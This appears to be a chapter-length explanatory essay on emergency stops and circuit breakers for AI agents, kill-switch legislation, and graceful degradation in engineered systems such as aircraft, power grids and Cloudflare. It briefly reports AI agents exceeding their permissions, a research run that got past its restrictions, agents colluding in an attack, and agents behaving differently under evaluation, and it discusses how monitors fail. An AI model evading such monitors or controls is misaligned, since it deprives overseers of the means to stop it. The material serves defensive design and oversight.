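In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests sending all of an agent's requests to other systems through one gateway and watching for sudden jumps in their rate, unusually large data transfers, and repeatedly refused requests. Refused requests are a useful early sign because the agent's permissions block them before they do damage. If an agent asks forty times for the payroll file, either somebody set it up badly or it is pursuing something outside its task. The firm can also count how often its rule gate and its AI judge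 disagree. Frequent disagreement suggests that the agent has moved into work that is hard to judge, but the count doesn't reveal problems that both checks miss.

The breaker can interrupt one action, one agent, the agent's credentials or the whole model. Credentials are the passwords and digital tokens that let an agent into other systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that killing an agent's process is not enough if its tokens stay valid. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 said isolating one computer may not contain an agent connected to many services.

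Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point in guidance published in August 2026. According to Gulf News, the centre said emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the link between agents and the computers that run their models. An agent that can't reach its model can't choose a next step, although any ordinary program it has already started will keep running. The centre also recommends watching for attempts to gain wider access, which is another reason to count refusals.

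Sherlock's other suggestion is credentials that expire. If each token lasts 15 minutes and a system run by someone else has to renew it, the agent loses its access within 15 minutes of the last renewal, even if a stop order never reaches it. But every agent then depends on the renewal system and loses access if that system fails, much as Amazon's servers lost their leases during the October 2025 outage.

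### Who may reset it

A person should reset the agent's breaker, not the agent itself, but which person is less obvious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI added after a model trained for long tasks misbehaved in internal use. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. Letting the user decide is quick, and the user probably knows the task best. But the user also wants the work finished, so for payments the firm would do better to have someone who isn't waiting for the result reset the breaker.

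It makes sense to let many people stop an agent and only a few restart it, because a needless stop might waste an hour's work, while a premature restart could repeat the original damage. The firm has to decide in advance who can do each. If the agent is part of software bought from a vendor, the firm and the vendor also have to agree which of them may stop it.

Resetting a breaker can cause an incident even if the trip was sensible. On 4 March 2026, a breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to OpenAI's models, while other software kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date (OpenAI, 2026). When the breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many machines out of service. Some customers' requests failed or slowed for about half an hour. An invoice agent could similarly release a morning's worth of queued payments, including some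 that staff had meanwhile made by hand. The firm should discard the queue on a reset, or at least recheck every item.

### A thousand false alarms for ten true ones

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. On average, it catches 9.9 harmful actions a day and misses one every ten days. It also flags about 1,000 harmless actions a day (0.001 × 999,990), so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are for harmful actions.

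This detector is very good. One of Yang's AI judges flagged a fifth of the harmless test actions. Those actions were probably harder to judge than ordinary office work, but at that rate the company would get 200,000 false alarms a day.

How many false alarms the company can tolerate depends on how it responds to each one. If every alarm stopped the whole model, it would stop about every 86 seconds. If each alarm stopped only one agent, and the company had 1,000 agents each taking 1,000 actions a day, about 63 per cent of the agents would stop needlessly at least once a day. Milder responses disrupt much less work, as some invented but plausible durations show.

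| Response | Effect of one false alarm | Cost of 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The action waits 30 seconds | 8 hours of agent time |
| Restrict | The agent can read but not change anything for 10 minutes | 167 hours of reduced service |
| Ask | A person spends 3 minutes checking | 50 hours of staff time |
| Stop | The agent is off for an hour, and a person spends 20 minutes on the restart | 1,000 hours of agent time and 333 hours of staff time |

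Having people review every alarm would take six or seven full-time staff, who would see roughly a hundred harmless actions for each harmful one and might well stop looking closely. Stopping the system at every alarm would take more than forty people for the restarts alone.

The milder responses also prevent less. A 30-second delay is useless unless something checks the action in that time. Since an alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being real, a full stop is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than about 100 times the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop costs £50, the threshold is about £5,000, which justifies stopping an overseas transfer of £40,000 but not a badly worded email to a colleague. The response should therefore depend on the action as well as the alarm, and some actions justify stopping immediately on weak evidence.

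The company can also check the alarms again before anyone acts on them. Because this second, slower check covers only the 1,010 flagged actions, it can cost hundreds of times as much per action as the first. If it clears 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, about 50 false and 9.4 real alarms remain, so roughly one in six is real. But the harmless actions that reach the slower check are the ones the faster check wrongly flagged. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, the slower one may clear only half of these actions, leaving 500 false alarms.

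OpenAI monitors its models in stages, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors that use little computing inspect a model's internal activity at every *token*, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which would be impractical if 99 alarms in 100 were false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, but it has not published how many of the alarms are false.

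### When the payment has already gone

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News describes a hypothetical agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. If the instruction is still in the firm's own queue, staff can delete it. If the bank has received it but hasn't carried it out, the bank may agree to cancel it. Once the money has arrived, somebody has to persuade the recipient to return it, which won't work if the recipient is a thief.

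*Reversal* restores the earlier state, as when staff put a supplier's old address back. *Compensation* is a new action that makes up for one that can't be reversed, such as a refund, a correction sent to everyone who got a wrong email, or a late fee paid to the supplier whose money went elsewhere. Both require a record of every action the agent took, with an identifier for each, and somebody with the authority and money to put things right. Both are much easier if the designer has already worked out a counter-action for each kind of action. When an action has none, such as disclosing a password, staff can only limit the damage, in that case by changing the password.

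The order of repairs can matter. Suppose the agent changed a supplier's bank details to a wrong account and then paid three invoices. If staff recover the money and pay again before they correct the details, the money goes to the wrong account again. Staff also need a way to tell whether a repair has gone through. If a refund request times out and somebody sends it again, the customer may get two refunds.

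Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself cause harm. If the agent has cancelled an old standing order for rent but not yet set up the new one, the landlord doesn't get paid. The designer could let the agent finish any task that takes a few seconds, but this would also let it finish a harmful one. It is safer to stop the agent immediately and give staff a list of half-finished work.

### When the check itself fails

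The designer also has to decide what happens to the agent's actions when the check that should approve them is down. A check that *fails closed* blocks every action until it is working again, while one that *fails open* lets every action through. Neither is always right, since the electric lock on a fire exit should release in a power cut but the lock on a bank vault should stay locked.

Suppose the company with a million actions a day has a gate that is down 0.1 per cent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Failing closed would block about 365,000 actions a year, nearly all of them harmless. Failing open would let the same number through unchecked, including about four harmful ones. Even when working, a gate that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions would miss about 37 a year, so failing open appears to add relatively little harm.

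That calculation assumes that outages and harmful actions are unrelated. An agent stuck in a loop may flood the gate with requests and bring it down just when the agent most needs stopping. An attacker who knows that the gate fails open has a reason to bring it down. An attacker can also bring down a gate that fails closed, but this only causes a loss of service.

The company doesn't have to make the same choice for every action. It could let agents keep reading public web pages while the gate is down but block payments and deletions. A research laboratory can usually let its gate fail closed, because an outage only delays its experiments. A pharmacy that depends on an agent to fill urgent prescriptions needs some other way to fill them before its gate can safely fail closed.

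### Time to detect and time to stop

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central stop service that fails closed. According to the company, as reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the service withholds further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test of the service's performance.

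The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the trouble and decide what to do. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's monitors flagged a research run that had got past its restrictions and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff only shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all.

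Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. The teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the activity continues for an hour, and the 35 seconds add about 1 per cent to that. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but shortening the hour would help much more.

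An agent that makes one payment a second can make 3,600 in that hour. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants in the May workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. For fast and costly actions, the breaker therefore has to trip automatically, with people investigating afterwards, but this brings back the problem of the thousand false alarms. A cap on total spending avoids most of that problem because nobody has to judge whether a payment is suspicious.

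### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST is the US standards agency, and the NSA and CISA are the two security agencies that helped write the earlier guide to agents. The title refers to "super intelligence", which is now the US administration's official term for AI. The National Law Review summarises the practices.

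| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Least privilege, quick ways to block or end an agent's activity, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | A defined boundary for each agent, decoys that reveal an agent outside it, logs that agents can't alter |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Saved copies of the model, automatic stops, a pause for similar agents, withdrawal of credentials |
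| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuilding from verified copies, replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Timelines shared with the organisations that the agent reached |

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or are tampered with. This leans towards failing closed. After an incident, agents should restart only when the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms are working and senior leaders accept the remaining risk.

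If a model is still in training, a careless recovery might teach it to repeat the bad action, or to do it less visibly, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The agencies ask developers of these models to design recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes.

They define a *control incident* as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits an operator has set on their task or the operator's means of overseeing them. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If the invoice agent exceeds its payment limit to meet a deadline, that is a control incident, but not if it does so because an attacker hid an instruction in a forged invoice. The distinction is useful in a report because the two cases need different repairs, but a circuit breaker can't use it because it has to stop the payment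 before anyone knows the cause.

Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the agencies overlooked the people these incidents harm. Four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and he thinks the true number is probably over 80. He writes that about half of the cases reached an outside organisation, and that none of the organisations he lists was training or testing agents at the time. He also criticises the monitoring advice for leaving out logins and tokens, the things an outside organisation can see and withdraw.

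The objection is partly right. Practice 8 tells developers to notify affected parties, including those that were not the final target, and to share timelines with them. But the document has little advice on what an affected hospital or ministry should do for itself, and the notice may come late. The article, whose author's company sells security services to such organisations, says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm one at three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence might be gone by the time they hear.

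### Stand-down drills

A *stand-down drill* tests whether an agent actually stops when told to and loses its access to other systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should pass one before they get access to real systems, especially in critical infrastructure.

The invoice firm could set up a copy of its payment system with no real money, start the agents, and issue the stop order halfway through a batch. Staff would then look for payments that arrive after the order, check whether the old credentials still work, and look for scheduled jobs still due to run. They should rely on the payment system's records, because an agent's statement that it has stopped is poor evidence.

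A circuit breaker has to monitor agents as a group, since a group can do things that none of its members does alone. In July's attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. That is only about 58 per agent, so a breaker that counted each agent's messages separately might not have tripped.

Most organisations have apparently never tested whether they can stop an AI system. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a Kiteworks survey in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so it has an interest in a high figure.

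A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in ten still has a 12 per cent chance of passing twenty drills in a row. A firm also has to repeat the drills whenever it connects its agents to something new. Agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a drill is more informative if the stop removes the agent's access than if it relies on the agent to obey.

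### The dispute over kill switches

Several politicians want the law to require a way to stop the most powerful models. Their proposals differ mainly in who would decide to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The Department of Homeland Security | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | One senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September 2026 |
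| Frontier Act, US House | The commerce secretary | Introduced in July 2026; a sponsor outlined revisions on 19 November |
| Executive order, California | Nobody yet | Asks experts for recommendations |

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the most detailed of these. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current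 term ends in early January 2027.

The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The Frontier Act might come closer to covering such an incident, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

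In the Senate, John Kennedy asked to speed up his own bill, which would leave the companies in control of the kill switch. Rand Paul objected that the broad requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection ended the fast track but did not defeat the bill. Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

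California's order asks for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to Gulf News. In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that the government rejected it, answering that the country can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop anyone from building or misusing them abroad. The article, written by an employee of the data company ThoughtSpot, instead favours having organisations withdraw one agent's access to one system.

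The British government's answer is a convincing argument against a switch for all AI, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that someone would first have to find every copy on every phone and laptop. The government's answer is a weaker argument against a bill like Lieu's, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can stop running it. Withdrawing access is the better response to a single misbehaving agent, but it would be slow if the same fault appeared in thousands of organisations at once.

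A more serious objection is that halting a widely used model would itself do harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that businesses could lose essential workflows overnight, particularly if officials used the power aggressively or without clear standards. False alarms are also a bigger problem for a national order than for a single agent. If an emergency justifies a shutdown once every 50 years, and officials mistakenly order one every ten years, five in six shutdowns will be mistakes. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may similarly suspend a whole system because they can't tell how far an incident has spread.

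This is a good reason to use the power in stages, and Lieu's bill allows an order to slow a system down before an order to shut it down. It is a weaker reason to have no switch, because the more hospitals and banks depend on one model, the more damage a serious fault in it could do while it keeps running. Hospitals and banks can also lose the model without a government order, as some of OpenAI's customers did for half an hour in March, so they need another way to keep essential services going whether or not Congress passes a law.

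## Graceful degradation: keeping the essential function

When engines, sensors or power stations fail, engineers usually keep essential services going through graceful degradation, the planned loss of less important functions. Each reduced level of service is a *degraded mode*, which the designer defines in advance. In many cars, for example, the engine limits its own power if certain sensors fail, so the driver can still reach a garage at low speed.

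| Design | What the system does after a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Goes to a safe state | A railway signal that turns red when its wiring breaks |
| Fail-stop | Halts in a way that other systems can detect | A computer that switches off when its two processors disagree |
| Fail-operational | Continues with full service | Flight controls that work normally after one of several computers fails |
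| Graceful degradation | Continues with reduced service | A car engine that limits its own power |

Redundancy is a way to achieve these four kinds of behaviour, not a fifth kind. When two processors disagree, their disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, so the pair can only stop. With three, the two that agree can outvote the other and keep running. A component also counts as fail-stop only if other components can detect that it has stopped. The measuring units on Ariane 501 did not meet this condition, because the main computer kept steering by their output.

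### Whether there is a safe state

The choice of design depends mainly on whether the system has a safe state that it can reach with the parts that still work.

A lift can reach a safe state quickly. If it starts to fall, brakes clamp onto the guide rails and hold it in place without electricity. The passengers are stuck, but they can wait for hours without harm, so a fail-safe design is enough. In a fire, it would not be enough, because a stopped lift would be dangerous.

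A reactor takes much longer to make safe. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off decay heat, which is what damaged the core at Three Mile Island. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power still produces roughly 200 MW just after shutdown and about 15 MW a day later, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. Shutting down the chain reaction can therefore be fail-safe, but the cooling has to keep working.

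An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, which may be three hours away over an ocean. It can get there without its ovens and film screens, and it can fly lower and slower on one engine, but it needs its flight controls the whole way.

### What the designer has to settle beforehand

Suppose the family with the cold house buys a 3-kilowatt generator for power cuts. The generator can't run everything, so they need to rank their appliances. The boiler's pump and the fridge come first, then the lights, and the oven last. They also need a trigger, such as a switch that cuts off the oven when the total load stays above 2.8 kilowatts for a few seconds.

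A lamp should show that the oven is off on purpose. Without the lamp, somebody may look for a fault in the oven, or plug in an electric grill and overload the generator again.

Reconnecting the oven is easy to get wrong. Disconnecting it lowers the load, so a switch that reconnects it as soon as the load falls will cycle it on and off until something breaks. The switch has to check that there is enough spare capacity to run the oven before reconnecting it. After a complete stop, it should also reconnect the appliances one at a time, so that their starting surges don't coincide.

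### Apollo 11's program alarms

During the first Moon landing, on 20 July 1969, the lunar module's guidance computer ran out of working memory five times but kept flying the spacecraft. It ran many small jobs in order of priority and began a new round of navigation and guidance calculations about every two seconds.

The extra work came from a radar that the astronauts needed only for finding the other half of their spacecraft. It was switched on in a mode that left its electrical supply out of step with the computer's, which produced up to about 12,800 meaningless signals a second. The computer took about 12 microseconds to count each one, so the signals used about 15 per cent of its time.

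The landing program had little more than that to spare. When Buzz Aldrin called up an extra display of altitude data, the computer could no longer finish one round of calculations before the next was due. Each unfinished round kept a block of memory in use, and soon no block was free for a new job. The computer then showed a 1202 alarm and restarted its software.

The programmers had prepared for restarts by having the essential jobs save their progress at fixed points. A restart discarded everything waiting, then resumed those jobs from the last saved point. This cleared the leftover rounds and Aldrin's display, while guidance, engine control and steering continued.

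The astronauts did not recognise the code, and Neil Armstrong asked for an explanation. In a rehearsal a few weeks earlier, flight controllers had needlessly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm, and afterwards they listed the alarms and what to do about each. In Houston, Jack Garman recognised the code, and Steve Bales told the flight director that the landing could go on. When Aldrin noticed that the alarm seemed to occur when his display was up, Houston offered to watch the altitude data for him, which moved a less important function to people who had time for it.

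Nobody had planned for the radar fault, but the programmers had planned for restarts, whether from overload or a brief loss of power. Degraded modes can therefore help with failures nobody foresaw, though designers still have to foresee which functions matter. The restarts worked partly because the overload was small. The radar kept sending signals, and if they had taken half the computer's time, the guidance calculations would have fallen behind however often the computer restarted.

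### Air France 447

Airbus aircraft with computerised controls have several *control laws*, sets of rules that determine how the computers respond when a pilot moves the stick.

| Law | Effect of moving the stick | Protection against mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The pilot asks for a manoeuvre, and the computers move the control surfaces to produce it | The computers prevent a stall, excessive speed, steep banking and overstressing the aircraft |
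| Alternate | Much the same for raising and lowering the nose, but in some cases more direct for rolling | Some protections remain, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Direct | The control surfaces move in proportion to the stick | Warnings only |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In normal law the computers keep the angle below that point, but this requires reliable measurements. If the airspeed sensors disagree, a protection could act on a false reading and make a sound aircraft harder to fly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. It therefore makes sense to withdraw the protections when the measurements are doubtful.

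On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

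The French investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the sensors gave bad readings for less than a minute. The degraded mode worked as designed. A message about the change appeared on the screen, and the other pilot read it out. But the crew apparently never understood that the aircraft had stalled, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The warning then became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system treated its angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. The controls also stayed in alternate law after the speed readings recovered, so the stall protection did not return.

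The design was only partly to blame. Holding the aircraft level would have avoided the accident, and other crews had got through similar sensor failures. But the BEA found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying this type of aircraft by hand at high altitude. In the degraded mode, they had to do this at night, in turbulence, with several other messages on the screen. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the air, the measurement that would have shown the stall most directly.

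### Disconnecting customers to save a grid

Grid operators degrade service by cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Alternating current in Europe reverses direction in a cycle that repeats 50 times a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in step with the large generators that produce it. If customers use more power than the generators receive from steam, water or wind, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, and they slow down. The frequency falls at a rate of roughly:

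Rate of fall = (50 × missing power) / (2 × stored energy)

If the frequency falls far enough, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. *Load shedding* interrupts this cascade. Relays in local substations measure the frequency and disconnect a block of customers when it drops below a set value, then more blocks if it keeps falling. The British scheme has nine stages and can disconnect up to 60 per cent of demand, according to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, a review by a joint committee of government and industry.

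Britain used the first stage at 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, after lightning hit a transmission line north of London. The line recovered in about 20 seconds, but the disturbance disconnected some small local generators, and the Hornsea wind farm and a steam turbine at Little Barford power station unexpectedly lost output. ESO, the company that operated the grid, describes the sequence in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

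| Event | Total generation lost | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators, wind farm and steam turbine | 1,131 MW | Falling fast |
| More small generators disconnect because of the rapid fall | 1,481 MW | 49.1 Hz |
| A gas turbine at Little Barford fails | 1,691 MW | 48.8 Hz |
| Relays disconnect about 1.15 million customers | | Starts to recover |
| A second gas turbine fails | 1,878 MW | Back to 50 Hz by 4:57 p.m. |

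ESO had enough automatic reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single source at the time. The spinning machines held about 210,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, so a 1,000 MW loss would lower the frequency by about 0.119 Hz a second, and a 1,131 MW loss by about 0.135. Many small generators had relays to shut them down if their local network was cut off from the grid, and these relays tripped when the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz a second. The extra 131 MW was therefore probably enough to cause the loss of another 350 MW.

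The shedding stopped the decline but reduced demand by less than planned. The first stage should have disconnected about 5 per cent of demand, but ESO counted 931 MW, or 3.2 per cent, and E3C gives 4.0 per cent. Some of the disconnected districts contained small generators, which were cut off along with the customers. *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019), a British government paper, puts the demand disconnected at about 973 MW and the generation lost with it at about 600 MW, leaving a net benefit of only 350 MW. Over the next three minutes, control-room staff brought in another 1,240 MW of reserve and response to restore normal frequency.

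The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* says the scheme arguably saved the grid from complete collapse. All customers had power again within 45 minutes. The scheme was much worse at prioritising customers. The rules did not require local network companies to protect essential services, and the scheme disconnected two hospitals and Newcastle airport, all of which had backup power. Two more hospitals lost their grid supply because of their own protection systems.

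About 60 trains around London shut down when the grid frequency dropped below 49 Hz, although their specification required them to keep running for a short time at frequencies down to 48.5 Hz. Drivers could restart half of them in about ten minutes. The rest needed a technician with a laptop, because a recent software change had removed the drivers' ability to reset them. Passengers had to evacuate 23 trains, and the operators cancelled 371 services. The grid corrected the disturbance in five minutes, but the disruption closed St Pancras and King's Cross stations for several hours.

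More reserve would have prevented the 45-minute power cut, but reserve and response already cost over £270 million a year, and E3C found only one similar event in the previous 25 years. It could well be cheaper to accept a rare power cut of this length and fix the trains.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the same kind of protection did not stop the grids of Spain and Portugal from collapsing. Over 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final expert report of March 2026.

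The trouble began with voltage. Generators and other equipment exchange *reactive power* with the grid. This power does no useful work, but it affects the voltage, and a generator that absorbs it helps to hold the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output dropped just after 12:32 p.m., they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Other plants then disconnected to protect themselves and stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

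*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists three large losses of generation: 355 MW at 12:32:57, 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* describes how frequency dropped to 48 Hz and relays began to disconnect customers. Two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected, and soon afterwards the whole system collapsed.

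The load shedding worked as designed, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. In Britain, the problem was a shortage of power, so cutting demand addressed it directly. In Spain, the falling frequency was a late effect of the high voltage. Disconnecting customers did not lower the voltage and may have raised it, since ENTSO-E found that lightly loaded lines had pushed it up earlier in the sequence.

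People had hardly any time to step in before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to a section of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's official scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power was available, but operators had to connect it by hand, and only about 58 per cent of its capacity was in use at 12:32.

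UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the experts' conclusion, based on simulations, that even much more energy stored in heavy spinning machines would not have kept the peninsula in step with Europe. Stored energy slows a fall in frequency, but it does not control voltage. The simulations therefore don't support some commentators' claim that the blackout happened because a grid with so much solar power had too few of these machines. The separation from France limited the damage, and the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance.

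The experts recommended automatic voltage control, defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage, and load shedding that takes account of local solar panels. If a district uses 10 MW and its own panels produce 6 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 4 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse, so the relay should leave that district connected.

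Restoring power was also slow. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. The experts want realistic restart tests at least every three years, but their recommendations are voluntary.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Software can fail much more abruptly than it has to. Cloudflare's network delivers pages for a large number of websites and blocks attacks on them. On 18 November 2025, many visitors to those sites began to see error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the errors to an optional feature, a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program).

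A file lists the traits the model should use. Cloudflare generates a new version every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the software that handled traffic had reserved memory for 200. A change to database permissions added duplicates that took the list past 200. The software checked the length and crashed because the list was too long.

The check detected the fault correctly, but the software responded to it in the wrong way. It could have rejected the new file and kept the previous one, leaving the model with a slightly out-of-date list. Instead, the failure to classify visitors stopped them from getting any page.

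An older version of the software failed more mildly. It kept delivering pages but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing, but those with rules to block bots turned away many real people, because a zero looked like a real result. An explicit "no score" would have been a better degraded mode, since each customer could then have decided how to handle unscored requests.

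Staff took a while to find the cause. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they manually restored an earlier good file and restarted the software. A backlog of logins and retries then overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour, a smaller problem similar to the metastable failures described earlier.

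On 5 December another bad configuration change disrupted 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out the company's remedies. Software that receives a bad file should fall back on tested default values, and if the bot model fails, traffic should pass with a reasonable default classification. Configuration changes should also reach the network in stages, as software updates already did, with automatic reversal if something goes wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the work was complete.

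These changes have drawbacks. If the system lets traffic through when the bot model is down (failing open), an attacker who can crash the model gets past it. Releasing updates in stages delays protection against new attacks, and fast protection was the reason for sending updates everywhere within seconds. Software that falls back on an old file can run on it for weeks without anyone noticing, so it needs to alert someone as soon as it rejects a new one.

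## Degraded modes for AI systems

When Cloudflare's bot model fails, the network can let visitors through without a score, but a hospital can't leave a chest scan unread. If an AI system reads 1,000 scans a day and issues the reports itself, the hospital can plan a series of modes, each giving the system less independence than the one before.

| Mode | How the hospital handles a scan | What triggers the mode | What must still work |
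|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | The system reads it and issues the report | Normal running | The model, its confidence scores, spot checks by doctors |
| Tighter limits | The system reports only on common, clear cases, and doctors read the rest | An unusual number of uncertain scans, or a new type of scanner | A reliable way to tell which scans are within the limits |
| Advising only | The system drafts a report, and a doctor decides | Spot checks find too many errors | Doctors with time to look at every scan |
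| Rule-based system | A simple program sorts scans by the urgency on the referral form, and doctors read them | The model is down or its output makes no sense | The referral data and the sorting program |
| People alone | Doctors read the scans in an order they choose | The hospital's network fails | The scanners, a screen attached to them, enough trained doctors |

A fault can move the hospital down several steps at once. The step down can be automatic, but a person should approve each step back up, for the same reason that an agent shouldn't reset its own breaker. Staff also need to see which mode is active. A doctor who thinks the system is still reporting on the clear cases may leave them unread.

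The triggers can't all depend on the model's confidence. If a fault makes the model confident about everything, it reports fewer uncertain scans, so a trigger that counts them would never trip. Spot checks avoid this problem, but they are slow. Suppose doctors recheck 50 scans a day and the system's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. They should now find about five errors a day instead of two or three, but even at the old rate they would find five or more on one day in ten. After a week the difference is clear, at about 35 errors instead of 17 or 18, but by then the system has made some 350 extra errors.

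### Declining the uncertain cases

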